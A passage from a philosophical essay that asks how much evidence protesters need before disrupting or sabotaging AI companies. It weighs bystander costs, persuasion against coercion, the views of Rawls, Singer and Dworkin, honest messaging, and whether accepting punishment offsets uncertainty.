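Lim's account also limits where Ruth may protest. He imagines activists disrupting a train used only by people who work for polluting companies. Even if the passengers are liable to some interference, commuting doesn't cause the pollution in the relevant sense, any more than eating breakfast does. Blockading the office interrupts the work Ruth objects to, but camping outside an engineer's house wouldn't, unless the engineer works from home.

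### Costs that fall on bystanders

The formula counts the 400 lost hours as a wrong only if Ruth's belief is false. This favors Ruth, because some of the 200 workers are cleaners or canteen staff, who aren't responsible for the danger even if it is real. A blockade that spills onto the road can also harm people outside the company, for example by delaying an ambulance.

Let C be the expected cost to people who are innocent whether the belief is true or false. It stays the same however good the evidence is, so the full condition is peB ≥ (1 − p)wH + wC. This gives

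**p\* = w(H + C) / (wH + eB).**

Suppose the blockade has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a death by delaying an ambulance. The expected loss is 400 hours, as much as all the waiting. With w at 10 and a 1 in 100 chance of success, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 1, so Ruth would have to be certain. If her chance of success were any lower, even certainty would not be enough. With a 1 in 10 chance of success, the threshold doubles from about 0.09 to 0.18.

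These figures are invented, and the real risk from a given blockade might be much smaller. But they show that a very small chance of irreversible harm can outweigh hundreds of hours of ordinary inconvenience, which gives protesters a strong reason to let emergency vehicles through.

A nonviolent protest can do a good deal of harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Joseph Raz's point that a legal strike by ambulance workers, or a block on an important road, may have worse consequences than minor vandalism. It can also be unclear whether a protest counts as nonviolent. Krahn (2025), in *Democracy, Disobedience, and Accountability*, notes that German criminal law may treat simply sitting on a road as violent coercion. If Ruth sits on a road in Berlin, the evidence she needs depends on what happens to the people stuck behind her, not on whether the law classes her protest as violent.

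Harm can also add up over a campaign. Between September and November 2021, the environmental group Insulate Britain peacefully blocked roads to push the British government into cutting emissions faster. Bryan puts the cost of policing this at over £4 million, and the protests also caused significant economic disruption and delayed travellers. If an hour of someone's time is worth £20 (another invented figure), £4 million is 200,000 hours, or half the number treated as equal to one death in the blockade example. The public paid for the policing whether or not the group was right. To make up for the policing alone, the campaign would have had to save half a life in expectation if w is 1, or five lives if w is 10.

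A campaign with a fair chance of changing national climate policy might well save more than five lives. Bryan thinks inaction on emissions does much more harm than the road blocks, and that this counts in the protesters' favour. But he thinks they still have a duty to check that their cause is not mistaken.

It also matters whether anyone pays compensation. Lost time can in principle be compensated, which was part of the case for thinking that Ruth's mistakes are less harmful. But few protesters could pay a £4 million bill, and many would refuse because they think their targets deserve the loss. If no one pays, the people who lost time are still harmed.

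### Is it fairer to burden those responsible?

Some philosophers have tried to show that the inconvenience a protest causes hardly counts against it. When climate activists occupied runways at Stansted Airport near London, 56 flights were cancelled. Piero Moraro argued that this did not reduce the travellers' autonomy overall, and may even have increased it. In his view, the activists interfered with the choice to board a plane, which reveals little about a person, but helped people make a more important choice about which climate policies to support.

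Lai and Lim find this unconvincing in *Environmental Activism and the Fairness of Costs Argument for Uncivil Disobedience* (2023). A trip can matter a great deal to someone even if it doesn't express their deepest values. Telling stranded passengers that they are being informed about the climate is also not much of an answer.

Lai and Lim base their own argument on fairness. No way of making laws is perfect, so even in a reasonably just society citizens have to put up with some unjust laws, provided that the burdens are not too heavy and don't always fall on the same people. Lai and Lim argue that if it is fair to expect people to bear the burdens of injustice, it is also fair to expect them to share the usually smaller burdens of ending it. They add that the protest must do some good, if only by making more people aware of the injustice.

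But for many injustices, we can identify the people who cause them and benefit from them, and it seems unfair to spread the burden of protest over everyone. Two Extinction Rebellion activists climbed onto a train at Canning Town station in London during the morning rush hour and unfolded a banner. Lai and Lim think the furious commuters had a point, since people who take public transport to work are among those least responsible for climate change. When members of an Australian group, Frontline Action on Coal, chained themselves to drilling rigs and blocked coal trains, the burden fell on a mining company and its business partners. Lai and Lim hold that the company could not complain of unfair treatment.

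Lai and Lim also say that a burden should count for less the more responsible its bearer is for the injustice. On this view, sabotage that hits only a polluter may be fairer than a peaceful protest that disrupts a whole city, and activists may sometimes have to choose it first. They leave open whether such sabotage is justified once considerations other than fairness are included.

One reply is that well-aimed protests tend to go unnoticed. According to *Can Climate Civil Disobedience Be Justified?*, blocking pipelines or sites that pollute rarely attracts much public attention, so campaigners have turned to inconveniencing the public. In the formula, they accept a higher C to get a higher e. Lai and Lim answer that the desire for coverage explains why activists chose the commuters but doesn't justify it. That seems right about the desire alone, but if the coverage would prevent many deaths,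 it could justify some delay to people who had done nothing wrong.

A more serious problem when the threat is disputed is that the discount for responsibility applies only if the protesters are right about who is responsible for what. If Ruth is wrong about AI, the engineers are as innocent as the commuters at Canning Town, and a protest aimed at them puts all the harm on a smaller group of innocent people.

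A protest that takes 400 hours from bystanders burdens innocent people by that amount whether or not the belief about AI is true. A protest that takes 400 hours from the company's staff burdens innocent people only if the belief is false, so the expected loss to the innocent is 400 × (1 − p), where p is the probability that the belief is true. If p is 0.95, this is 20 hours, and the targeted protest could take twenty times as many hours before it lost its advantage. If p is 0.1, it is 360 hours, and a targeted protest that took 12% more hours than the other would be worse. The weaker the evidence, the less reason there is to prefer a more harmful protest against the company to a less harmful one that affects everyone.

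Sabotage is often very costly. Lai and Lim discuss two women who delayed work on the Dakota Access oil pipeline in the United States for several weeks by setting fire to heavy machinery and cutting through valves. They did millions of dollars of damage. Lai and Lim assume that many mining companies have long known how much damage they do. By contrast, an AI engineer who has read the warnings and sincerely rejects them may be responsible for taking a risk, but that is harder to establish than responsibility for a harm she knows about.

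In *Protesting ethically* (2024), Singer and Skladany consider both the size of the burden and who bears it. They propose a proportionality test modelled on the one for harm to civilians in war. They think disrupting people who have the power to cut emissions is easier to justify than stopping parents from driving their children to school. They also think that even a small chance of alerting people to climate change outweighs the disappointment of tourists who temporarily cannot see the *Mona Lisa*. Yet they accept that a protest for a mistaken cause may be unethical even if it causes only minor inconvenience. These claims are compatible, because a good chance of preventing something terrible can justify inconveniencing tourists, but merely having a theory does not.

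### Sit-ins, chains, broken windows and hunger strikes

Protests that all pass for nonviolent, at least on some definitions, can differ greatly in the harm they do.

| Protest | Who bears the harm | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|
| Sit-in at a door | Staff and visitors who cannot get in | Mostly. Access returns when the protesters leave or the police remove them. |
| Chained door | The same people, and anyone who needs to get in or out in an emergency | Usually, but not if someone dies in a fire. |
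| Property damage | The owner or insurer, and anyone who relies on what is broken | Money will replace a window. It may not restore lost data or a service that someone needed that day. |
| Hunger strike | The striker, and people who care about the striker | Usually after a short fast. A long one can cause permanent injury or death. |

Chaining the only exit from a crowded building would be more dangerous than Ruth's sitting, because she can stand up when she hears a fire alarm, while the exit would stay locked. She would need far better evidence to chain that exit than to break one of the building's windows at night, though most people would call breaking the window more violent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some scholars treat property damage as its own category, neither violent nor nonviolent. That fits this comparison better than counting all property damage as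 violence.

Property damage may still need better evidence than its repair cost alone would require, because it can alienate a cause's allies. Lai and Lim report that when members of the Earth Liberation Front, a radical environmental group, set fire to a ski resort at Vail, other environmental groups quickly condemned them. If two acts do the same damage, the one that drives allies away has a lower e, and so a higher threshold.

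The hunger strike is the hardest case to classify. The striker has chosen to bear most of the harm herself, so the extra weight on harming innocent people doesn't apply to that harm, and very little falls on anyone else. She may need hardly any evidence as far as other people's rights are concerned, but she may still be putting pressure on them. Gandhi thought that hunger strikes were coercive and violent, though he approved of fasts that worked by moral persuasion. An executive might change his policy because he cannot bear to let a stranger die, even though his views on AI are the same as before.

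The hunger striker has her own reason to want good evidence. If she fasts to death, she loses her life whether or not she is right about the danger. Even if she values a stranger's life as much as her own, the fast would have to save more than one other person in expectation to be worth it.

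## Does a public appeal need less certainty than an act of prevention?

Suppose Owen gives up the idea of hurting anyone and instead cuts the power to the company's computers, to stop it from training a model he thinks is dangerous. The same week, Ruth and her friends close the company's office for a morning and hand out leaflets asking the public to demand a halt to the training. Each act costs the company £50,000 and injures nobody. If Ruth still needs less evidence than Owen, it can't be because she does less harm.

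She may need less certainty than Owen because she leaves the decision to other people, while he gives nobody a chance to correct him. If the public reads her leaflet and thinks she is wrong, the training carries on and her mistake has wasted a morning's work.

### How other people can catch a mistake

We can estimate how much difference this makes by ignoring the £50,000 and looking only at what happens if the training stops. If the danger is real, stopping prevents a harm, B. If it isn't, stopping causes a loss, L, such as the medicines that the model would have helped to discover. Let e be the chance that an act leads to a halt if the danger is real, and f the chance that it does so if the danger is imaginary. With p as the probability of danger, the act is worthwhile when peB ≥ (1 − p)fL, so the threshold is

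**p\* = fL / (fL + eB).**

Owen's sabotage works equally well whether he is right or wrong, so e and f are equal and cancel out. If B and L are also equal, he needs a 0.5 probability that the danger is real. Ruth has to convince people, and we might hope that this is easier when the danger is real. If her chance of bringing about a halt is 1 in 10 when the danger is real and 1 in 100 when it isn't, and B and L are still equal, her threshold is only about 0.09.

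But this advantage depends on the public being able to tell real dangers from imaginary ones. If they can't, Ruth's threshold goes back up to 0.5. If vivid false alarms move them more easily than dull true ones, reversing the two chances, the threshold rises to 0.91, and her leaflets need better evidence than Owen's sabotage.

The public is also a poor check on Ruth if it relies on the same sources she does, because its agreement then adds no independent evidence. Much of the best evidence about AI is private, so a regulator with the power to demand it could catch mistakes that passers-by could not. Ruth therefore has a stronger case for acting with less certainty if she is asking for an inspection than if she is trying to frighten people into demanding a ban.

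### Rawls and clear injustice

The idea that civil disobedience is a kind of public speech owes much to Rawls, but he did not think it allowed protesters to act on weak evidence. In his account, they address the majority's sense of justice by appealing to principles that most citizens already accept, and the electorate is the final court of appeal. Since the appeal works only if the majority can recognise the wrong, he thinks people should normally limit disobedience to serious and clear injustices, above all violations of basic liberties. If a law stops a minority from voting, anyone can see what is wrong without studying how the country's institutions work.

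Economic injustice is harder to see. Rawls's difference principle permits economic inequalities only if they benefit the worst off, but judging whether a tax law satisfies it requires speculative theories, a mass of statistics and "shrewd judgment and plain hunch". Reasonable people disagree about the answer. Self-interest distorts their judgment, and even someone who overcomes it will struggle to convince others that she has. Rawls therefore thinks that people should normally leave tax disputes to ordinary politics, as long as their basic liberties are secure.

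The danger from AI is much more like the effects of a tax law than like a ban on voting, because it depends on disputed forecasts about systems nobody has built. Rawls's restriction concerns how easily people can recognise a wrong, as well as how much the wrong matters. So if Ruth's leaflet says that the company is endangering everyone's lives, she doesn't meet his standard, even though staying alive matters more than any liberty.

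Ruth could make the more modest claim that the company is risking other people's lives without asking them. Nobody disputes that it hasn't asked, but a careful driver doesn't ask pedestrians either, so the lack of consent is a grave wrong only if the risk is substantial. Still, Ruth would not have to show that a catastrophe is likely. She could point out that even METR, in its fairly reassuring review, did not think Anthropic had confidently ruled out misalignment.

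A better reason for thinking that an appeal can rest on less evidence is that the person making it can choose what to claim and what to ask for. A modest chance of disaster may justify a demand for independent testing, even if it falls far short of justifying closing the company. Owen has no such choice, because cutting the power makes sense only if the danger is serious enough to justify stopping the work.

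Rawls thinks that a country whose right to fight a war is "questionable and uncertain" must observe stricter limits on how it fights, and may have to give up methods that would be permissible in a clear case of self-defence. If the same holds for protest, doubts about AI would restrict Ruth to milder methods without ruling out protest. Rawls does not draw this conclusion, and his clarity requirement suggests that he would want her to stay within the law.

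Rawls allows that mistaken people can give useful warnings. He thinks pacifists are wrong to reject every war, but that their protests may make justice more secure overall because governments are so prone to fight unjust wars. A country whose companies are racing to build powerful AI may likewise be better off with some citizens who worry too much. But Rawls's pacifist only refuses to fight and doesn't stop willing soldiers from reaching their barracks.

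### Asking the majority to think again

Peter Singer thought that Rawls made injustice look much easier to identify than it is. In an extract from *Democracy and Disobedience* (1973), reprinted in Bedau's *Civil Disobedience in Focus*, Singer discusses two of Rawls's examples, religious freedom and the vote. Several American groups used hallucinogenic drugs in their ceremonies, but only one had legal permission. Were the others victims of religious repression? Does denying children the vote violate equal liberty? It may seem obvious that it doesn't, just as it seemed obvious to many respectable people a century earlier that women and black people should not vote. A rule that permits civil disobedience only against obvious injustice may therefore exclude protesters just when most people are badly wrong about what is unjust.

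Singer also denies that protesters may appeal only to principles the community already shares. Rawls holds that cruelty to animals is wrong but falls outside justice, and Singer objects that, on this view, no amount of such cruelty could justify disobedience. On Singer's view, Ruth could ask the public to adopt a new principle, for example that no company may gamble with the survival of the species, however good the odds.

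Singer treats some disobedience as a plea for reconsideration. A majority may make a decision without realising what is at stake or foreseeing the suffering it will cause. Voting also takes no account of how strongly people feel, so a majority that hardly cares can outvote a minority that cares desperately. Protesters can test how much the majority cares by causing a minor nuisance. If the majority gives way to avoid it, it probably never cared much about the policy. If the majority puts up with the nuisance, the protesters must assume that it does care, and they have to stop once it is clear that it will not reconsider.

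On this account, Ruth mainly needs to show that the public hasn't thought about AI properly, and she could have good evidence of that even if her evidence of danger is patchy. That claim was easier to defend before well-known people like Christiano and Hinton were giving the warnings in public. Ruth can still say that hearing a warning is different from deciding what to do about it, and that nobody has asked the public to decide.

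The argument about strength of feeling helps Ruth less. It suits policies that hurt a minority, because the majority can learn something about the harm from the minority's distress. Ruth thinks that AI threatens the majority too. Her distress shows that she is sincere, but it isn't evidence that she is right about the threat.

She will also find the duty to stop hard to accept. If the public listens carefully and says no, Singer would have her go home, even though she believes the refusal may kill everyone. But if she intends to keep blocking the door until she gets her way, she isn't leaving the decision to other people, so the lower threshold for a public appeal doesn't apply to her.

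William Smith's account depends less on who is right. According to St. Gallen Symposium's *A Tolerated Margin of Mess?*, a 2004 paper by Smith defends disobedience in constitutional democracies when public debate leaves people out, is manipulated by powerful participants, or is poorly informed. The article argues that climate protesters can make all three complaints because future generations have no vote, energy companies tried to manipulate public opinion, and the activists have the scientific evidence on their side.

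Ruth can make the first complaint just as easily, because AI could affect children and foreigners who have no say. She would need more evidence for the second, since a company may keep information private for ordinary reasons of security or competition. As for the third, the public certainly lacks a lot of relevant evidence, but unlike the climate protesters, Ruth can't say that informed opinion supports her, and the missing evidence might be reassuring. If a debate has stalled because people lack the facts, the obvious demand is to release them. Smith's argument therefore gives her good grounds to protest for disclosure and outside testing, but much weaker grounds to demand that the company close.

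### Dworkin on nuclear missiles

The closest precedent for a protest against a disputed technological danger is probably the 1980s campaign against the American nuclear missiles that NATO stationed in Western Europe. Ronald Dworkin discussed it in a paper for a 1983 conference of the German Social Democrats in Bonn, which became the essay "Civil Disobedience and Nuclear Protest" in *A Matter of Principle* (1985). He wanted a "working theory" that would judge disobedience by the kind of conviction behind it, so that people could agree on when it was right without agreeing about the missiles. Richard Norman welcomed this aim in a reply with the same title. He complained that philosophers usually conclude only that disobedience may be justifiable if the issue is serious enough and other methods have failed, which settles very little in practice.

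Dworkin distinguished three kinds of disobedience:

- **Integrity-based disobedience** is a refusal to do something that one's conscience forbids. Before the American Civil War, the law could require a Northerner to help return an escaped slave. Someone who refused did not have to campaign against the law first, because he would have had to do wrong in the meantime. Nor did he have to show that his refusal would change anything.
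- **Justice-based disobedience** opposes a policy by which the majority wrongs a minority, as the civil rights sit-ins opposed segregation. Since these protesters want to end the policy, Dworkin expected them to try ordinary politics first and to hold back if disobedience would make matters worse.
- **Policy-based disobedience** opposes a policy as foolish or dangerous for everyone, including the majority that supports it. Dworkin thought that most of the protest against the missiles was of this kind. The protesters believed that the missiles made nuclear war more likely and the governments believed that they made it less likely, but both wanted to avoid a war.

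He also distinguished persuasive strategies from non-persuasive ones, which make a policy so costly or inconvenient that the majority drops it without changing its mind.

Persuasion is the easier strategy to defend, because the majority still makes the decision. Dworkin thought pressure could sometimes be right against an injustice, since a majority has no right to oppress people. Even then, protesters must believe that the injustice is deep and that neither politics nor persuasion will end it soon. Their methods must be nonviolent, have a reasonable chance of success and be unlikely to backfire.

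Putting pressure on people over a question of policy is much harder to defend. The protesters claim only that the majority has misjudged what is good for everyone, not that it has exceeded its authority. But somebody has to make that judgment, and in a democracy the majority does. If opponents of the missiles could block roads until the government gave in, supporters could do the same, and the outcome would depend on who could block more roads. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Dworkin among the philosophers who have likened civil disobedience to political "blackmail".

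Dworkin doubted that the missile protests could be defended as persuasion either. Whether a new missile deters an attack or provokes one is a complicated question, and he did not think trespassing at a military base would help the public understand it.

Norman rejected Dworkin's conclusion about the missiles. Robert Goodin objected to the distinction between justice and policy on which it rested, arguing that the line is flimsy and arbitrary. *Beyond the Law*, Commentary's review of Dworkin's book, notes that he thought the state should be lenient with people who disobey on principle, so the distinction had practical consequences.

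### Is AI a question of policy or justice?

Ruth's protest is not integrity-based, because nobody is ordering her to build AI. If an engineer refused a legal order to hand over dangerous code, that refusal might be integrity-based.

Ruth's protest looks mostly policy-based. A disaster that killed everyone would also kill the company's own staff and shareholders, and their children, so they are not sacrificing other people for their own benefit. They think the danger is small or manageable, and Ruth thinks they are wrong. On Dworkin's view, that would allow her at most to try to persuade people.

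But she is also complaining about an injustice, because a few people will get the profits while everyone shares the risk. A shepherd who has never used a computer would be in as much danger as the company's chief executive. The chief executive's own danger doesn't defeat the complaint, any more than a factory owner can excuse polluting a river by drinking from it. An act can be both a foolish policy and a wrong to the people it endangers, which supports Goodin's objection.

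Dworkin's argument against pressure also assumes that a majority has made the decision. Voters did not choose the company's plans, so Ruth is directly obstructing its board of directors rather than the electorate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many scholars accept that civil disobedience can target private bodies such as banks and laboratories. But if a parliament has debated and rejected a ban on advanced AI, Ruth also overrides parliament's decision by forcing the company to stop.

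To help identify what Ruth objects to, suppose her country holds a fair and well-informed referendum on AI, and 60% of voters want the work to continue. If she then stops protesting, her complaint was that nobody had asked the public. If she continues because she thinks the voters have misjudged the danger, her complaint is about policy. If she continues because she thinks 60% of a country has no right to gamble with the lives of the other 40%, or with the lives of foreigners, her complaint is about justice.

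The complaint about justice could entitle her to apply more pressure, but she would still need evidence of danger. Majorities often impose small risks on minorities, as when they approve a new airport, and we don't normally think this entitles the people under the flight path to close it. Informed people dispute whether the risk from AI is small.

### When an appeal is also an obstacle

If Ruth only wants to say something, it isn't clear why she needs to break the law. In a 1976 paper that also appears in Bedau's collection, John Morreall argues that nearly all civil disobedience involves some coercion. He reasons that students who occupy a university building could reach as large an audience legally, so they must also want to pressure the administration. He thinks blocking a train has much more in common with a physically violent protest than with writing letters.

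Morreall is too quick to assume that a legal protest would reach as many people as an illegal one. Newspapers rarely report that someone has handed out leaflets, while the St. Gallen article notes that even the prospect of civil disobedience tends to attract the media. Ruth may be breaking the law simply to be heard. But Morreall is right that a blockade can be both a public appeal and an act of prevention.

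In *Domination and Disobedience*, Aitchison (2018) defines coercion as interfering with someone's choices to make them do what they otherwise would not. The interference must significantly affect their interests, so threatening to sing in an irritating voice until someone leaves your house doesn't count. He suggests that blocking a road for an hour is an inconvenience, while blocking it for a week is coercive. Many protests have both persuasive and coercive elements, and even a peaceful march imposes some burdens and gives some hint that disorder could follow.

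These elements need different amounts of evidence. If Ruth closes the office for a month, the work will stop for a month even if everybody who reads her leaflet thinks she is wrong. In the earlier example, she had a 1 in 10 chance of persuading people to halt the training if the danger was real, and a 1 in 100 chance if it wasn't. Suppose a longer blockade adds a 1 in 10 chance of stopping the training directly, whether or not the danger is real. Adding the chances together gives 0.2 for e and 0.11 for f. Her threshold rises from about 0.09 to about 0.35, most of the way to Owen's 0.5. (This still ignores the harm to the people she shuts out, which would raise it further.)

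Some philosophers would not allow her to go nearly that far. Aitchison reports that Smith, Kimberley Brownlee and Daniel Markovits all allow limited coercion to bring neglected views into public debate, but not to obstruct or reverse a decision directly. Aitchison himself goes further, defending coercion against people who use unchecked power in ways that seriously damage others' lives, where that power also denies reasoned argument a fair chance. Ruth may well think this describes the AI industry, but she would have to show that the companies are seriously harming people or will do so, and the evidence for that is disputed.

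The same difficulty affects an argument from the climate movement. *Undemocratic Climate Protests* (García Gibson, 2021) argues that coercive protests are sometimes undemocratic, because they don't always improve public debate and they give protesters a kind of control over official decisions that isn't available to everyone affected. But it defends some undemocratic protests because climate change threatens hundreds of millions of lives, which it argues outweighs the right to democracy when there is no other way to limit warming. Even readers who accept this would have to be confident about the threat before setting democracy aside. Climate protesters can appeal to well-established science, while Ruth would be relying on forecasts that many informed people reject.

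Some radicals no longer expect an appeal to work. McLaughlin (2024), in *Existential Risk, Climate Change, and Nonideal Justice*, quotes Lierre Keith's view that no mass movement will form in time to save the planet. Andreas Malm, who defends sabotaging fossil fuel infrastructure, says the weight to be set against property rights "must tend towards the infinite". McLaughlin thinks it plausible that a threat of extinction affects which protests are permissible, but he also takes seriously the worry that talk of emergencies lets people skip the usual standards of justification. He does not settle the matter, and he warns that opponents of climate action often try to obstruct protesters by accusing them of exaggerating. Someone who says there is no time to convince the public is acting without the public's judgment, and so has to meet the same standard as Owen.

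### The duty not to mislead

Even a protester who obstructs nothing needs as much evidence as anyone else to assert that a danger exists, although she needs less to make a public appeal about it than to act to prevent it. If Ruth thinks there is a one in ten chance of catastrophe, she shouldn't hold up a placard that says "AI will kill us all". She doesn't believe it, and people who trust her will be far more frightened than her evidence warrants. If she has good grounds for the figure, she could honestly write "A one in ten chance of disaster, and nobody asked us".

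Exaggeration also defeats the purpose of leaving the decision to others. The public can catch Ruth's mistakes only if it knows how strong her evidence is. Aitchison counts deliberate deceit as a form of coercion because it corrupts the grounds on which people choose. If Ruth wins a ban by inventing an expert consensus, she has bypassed the public's judgment almost as effectively as Owen did by cutting the power.

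Unfortunately, protesters have a strong incentive to oversimplify. "Stop AI" fits on a banner more easily than a sentence about the conditional probability of losing control of future models. The St. Gallen article describes exploratory research by Wieringa (2020), who found that civil disobedience was more effective at getting good media coverage when its claims were simpler.

A false alarm can also make people less willing to listen to the next warning. Suppose campaigners warn about five separate systems, each with an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster. There is a 59% chance that none of them will. In that case the 10% estimates could still have been right, but if the campaigners had announced five certain disasters, the public would have good reason to ignore their sixth warning. Ruth should therefore say in advance how likely she thinks the danger is and what would change her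 mind.

### Does disruption change minds?

Experiments suggest that disruptive protest often reduces public support. *The Activist's Dilemma* (Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments in which participants learned about protests of varying extremity. Protests counted as extreme if people saw them as harmful, highly disruptive or both, such as those that involved blocking highways or vandalising property. The movements ranged from animal rights to opposition to abortion and to Donald Trump. In all six experiments, participants supported movements less when they used more extreme methods. In five, they also became less supportive of the cause itself, and their previous politics made little difference. This seems to have been mainly because participants thought the extreme actions were immoral and so identified less with the protesters.

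This is evidence against the idea that a blockade is a good way to ask the public to reconsider. The researchers call it a dilemma because extreme protests can also raise awareness and put pressure on institutions. Ruth may need to disrupt something to get attention, but the disruption may make the people who notice her support her cause less.

Other groups in her movement may still benefit. *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and the other about the climate. Participants supported a moderate group more when its movement also included a radical group. The effect came from the radical group's tactics, not its aims. Property destruction or violence by the radicals made the moderates look more reasonable by contrast, even though the moderates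 were described in the same way.

If this carries over to AI, Ruth's blockade could win support for a more cautious organisation lobbying for safety tests, because that organisation would look mild beside her. This benefit would raise e in the formula. But the blockade would not have helped the public judge the danger any better. The organisation would gain support just as easily if the danger were imaginary, so f would rise as well.

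Neither set of experiments tested a protest about AI, and people may react differently to a danger they know less about. Both sets measured immediate reactions to descriptions of protests, but a real campaign can go on for years and change what people talk about. Wieringa's research is consistent with the experiments in one respect, since it found that journalists tend to write about the obstruction and not the cause when protesters get in people's way.

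For Ruth, the most worrying result is that people who disliked a protest became less sympathetic to its cause. Blocking a highway has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous, so anyone who changes their mind about the danger because she blocked one is not correcting a mistake of hers. The case for a lower threshold for appeals relied on the public to sort true warnings from false ones. If people judge a warning largely by the speaker's manners, they may dismiss a true one from Ruth and accept a false one from somebody more polite.

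## Does accepting punishment make up for uncertainty?

If people judge a warning by how the speaker behaves, Ruth can behave well after the blockade by waiting for the police, admitting what she did and going to jail without complaint. Many people feel that this makes up for some of the doubt about her cause, because she herself bears the punishment for acting on her beliefs.

In *Hind Swaraj* (1909, reproduced in the digital archive Literature of Colonial South Asia), Gandhi describes a passive resister as someone who disobeys a law and accepts the penalty. If this method is used in a cause that turns out to be unjust, he writes, "only the person using it suffers". He argues that because nobody can claim to be absolutely in the right, we should choose a method that doesn't make other people suffer for our mistakes.

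This is a good argument for someone who refuses to do what a law requires, but it is much weaker for a blockade that makes 200 workers lose two hours each. If Ruth then spends two weeks in jail, she loses 336 hours, and the workers have still lost their 400. Her suffering adds to the total loss from a mistake but does not compensate the workers, so H in the threshold formula stays the same.

So if accepting punishment allows Ruth to act on weaker evidence, it must do so in some other way. It might show respect for the law, prove that she is sincere, discourage people from disobeying carelessly, or let a court review what she did.

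### Respect and sincerity

Rawls treats accepting the legal consequences as a sign of fidelity to law. He contrasts the civil disobedient with a militant who thinks the whole system is deeply unjust. The militant may try to escape the penalty, because accepting it would mean acknowledging a constitution he opposes.

Ruth's willingness to accept punishment shows only her attitude to the law. A person can have great respect for the courts and still believe, without evidence, that a company's computers are dangerous. Her respect may reassure people who fear that her example will spread disorder, which would slightly reduce the harm her protest does. But it has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous or on how carefully she has looked into it.

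Sincerity may seem more relevant. Rawls says that open, nonviolent protesters give a "bond" of their sincerity, since it is hard to convince others, or even to be sure oneself, that one is acting from conscience. Lord Hoffmann, a British judge, said similarly in a case about damage to military bases that protesters "vouch the sincerity of their beliefs by accepting the penalties", a passage quoted in the Court of Appeal's *Roberts & Ors v R* (2018). Wynd Kaufmyn, who went to jail in August 2026 after a blockade of OpenAI's offices, said she was willing to do so to "sound the alarm", according to IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026).

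But willingness to suffer is evidence of conviction, and mistaken people may have just as much conviction. Imagine that Ruth's cellmate is in jail because she blocked the door of a government office to protest limits on AI, which she thinks will delay cures and cost millions of lives. She wants the work to go faster and Ruth wants it stopped, so at least one of them is wrong, even though both have given up two weeks.

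Suppose a passer-by gives Ruth's warning a 10% chance of being true before she goes to jail. If people with true warnings and people with false ones are equally ready to go to jail, he should still give it 10% afterwards. If those with true warnings are twice as ready, the probability rises to about 18%. If those with false warnings are twice as ready, because more of them are zealots, it falls to about 5%. Nobody has good figures on how ready the two groups are relative to each other.

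Ruth's willingness to go to jail makes it less likely that she is lying, which would matter to someone who suspected that a rival company was paying her. But most people who doubt the danger from AI think the protesters are wrong, not dishonest. And Ruth can hardly treat her own willingness to suffer as a reason to think she is right, because it gives her no more evidence when she is deciding whether she has enough to act on.

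### Does a price make people careful?

Someone who expects to spend two weeks in jail has a reason to read about the threat first. If penalties work this way, they affect how carefully people form their beliefs, and therefore how well justified those beliefs are.

The penalty is the same whether the protester is right or wrong. People normally lose the money they put up as a bond only if they break their word, but Ruth spends her two weeks in jail even if she is right about AI. The prospect of jail therefore makes her consider how much the cause matters to her, as well as whether it is mistaken.

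Requiring protesters to accept punishment can also discourage the wrong people. Suppose two protesters have the same evidence, which makes the danger 10% likely. One believes it is 10% likely, but the other has talked herself into believing it is 95% likely. Each would accept up to 100 days in jail to protest against a danger she was sure of, and proportionately fewer for an uncertain one, so the first would accept up to 10 days and the second up to 95. A two-week sentence would deter the first, who read the evidence correctly, but not the second.

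The more confident protester also has less incentive to check whether she is right. Suppose each of them could spend a day putting her case to a well-informed critic. If she thinks the critic has a one-in-five chance of talking her out of the protest, she can expect to avoid 2.8 days of jail, so the day is worthwhile. If she thinks the chance is one in a hundred, she can expect to avoid little more than three hours. Overconfident people, who most need to check, therefore see the least reason to do so.

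How much a person loses by going to prison also depends on their circumstances. *Roberts* concerned three men who climbed onto lorries taking drilling equipment to a fracking site near Blackpool in July 2017. One of them, Simon Blevins, was a research scientist whose university could keep his job open for three months, and the trial judge sentenced him to sixteen months in prison. An unemployed man would have lost less by serving the same sentence, however good or bad his evidence was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions two related worries. William Scheuerman thinks nobody can reasonably expect protesters to accept very long sentences or heavy fines, and Kent Greenawalt points out that punishment may prevent them from helping other people by protesting again.

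### What can a court check?

A trial could in principle test Ruth's belief itself. She would have to explain her reasons in public, lawyers could question her, and experts could say where she had gone wrong.

In an ordinary trespass case, however, the main issue is whether she was in the doorway. The Court of Appeal said in *Roberts* that it is not a court's job to decide the merits of controversial issues. The court considered how much harm the men had done and how culpable they were, and took no position on fracking. Some defences would bring the protesters' reasons into the case, but a judge might not allow those defences.

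In October 2023, two supporters of Just Stop Oil, a British climate campaign, sprayed orange paint on the Radcliffe Camera, a historic building in Oxford. According to the campaign (Just Stop Oil, 2026), the judge ruled out two defences before the trial and suggested that he could suspend their sentences if they pleaded guilty, but that they might go to prison if a jury convicted them. They received suspended sentences in September 2026. An offer like this rewards protesters for giving up a trial, so those who accept punishment most readily also give the court the least to review.

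Even a thorough trial would come too late for the workers Ruth had shut out, though it might teach later protesters something. If a court heard the evidence about AI and explained why Ruth's claim was too weak, anyone who repeated the claim without addressing the court's reasons would have less excuse. But most of the evidence METR found useful is private, and a jury would be unlikely to see it.

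### Is there a duty to accept punishment at all?

A woman who breaks a neighbour's window to rescue a child owes the neighbour an explanation, but that doesn't mean anyone should punish her. Moraro (2018) makes a similar distinction in *On (not) Accepting the Punishment for Civil Disobedience*, arguing that civil disobedients are answerable to their fellow citizens but are not liable to punishment merely for breaking the law. In his view, citizens owe the law respect, which is different from simple obedience, so an act isn't wrong merely because it is illegal.

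Moraro still thinks the protester has to stand trial, because the state, acting for the community, may call her to answer for her actions. She may also have practical reasons to accept the sentence, for example if running away would encourage unrest or obscure her message.

Moraro's defence doesn't show that Ruth owes nothing if she is wrong. Keeping 200 people out of their office is more than breaking the law, so she may be liable for that. His defence also assumes that the disobedient is protesting against a law that violates people's autonomy. Ruth would have to extend it to a company's plans, and if the company is harmless, it is hard to see how its plans violate anyone's autonomy.

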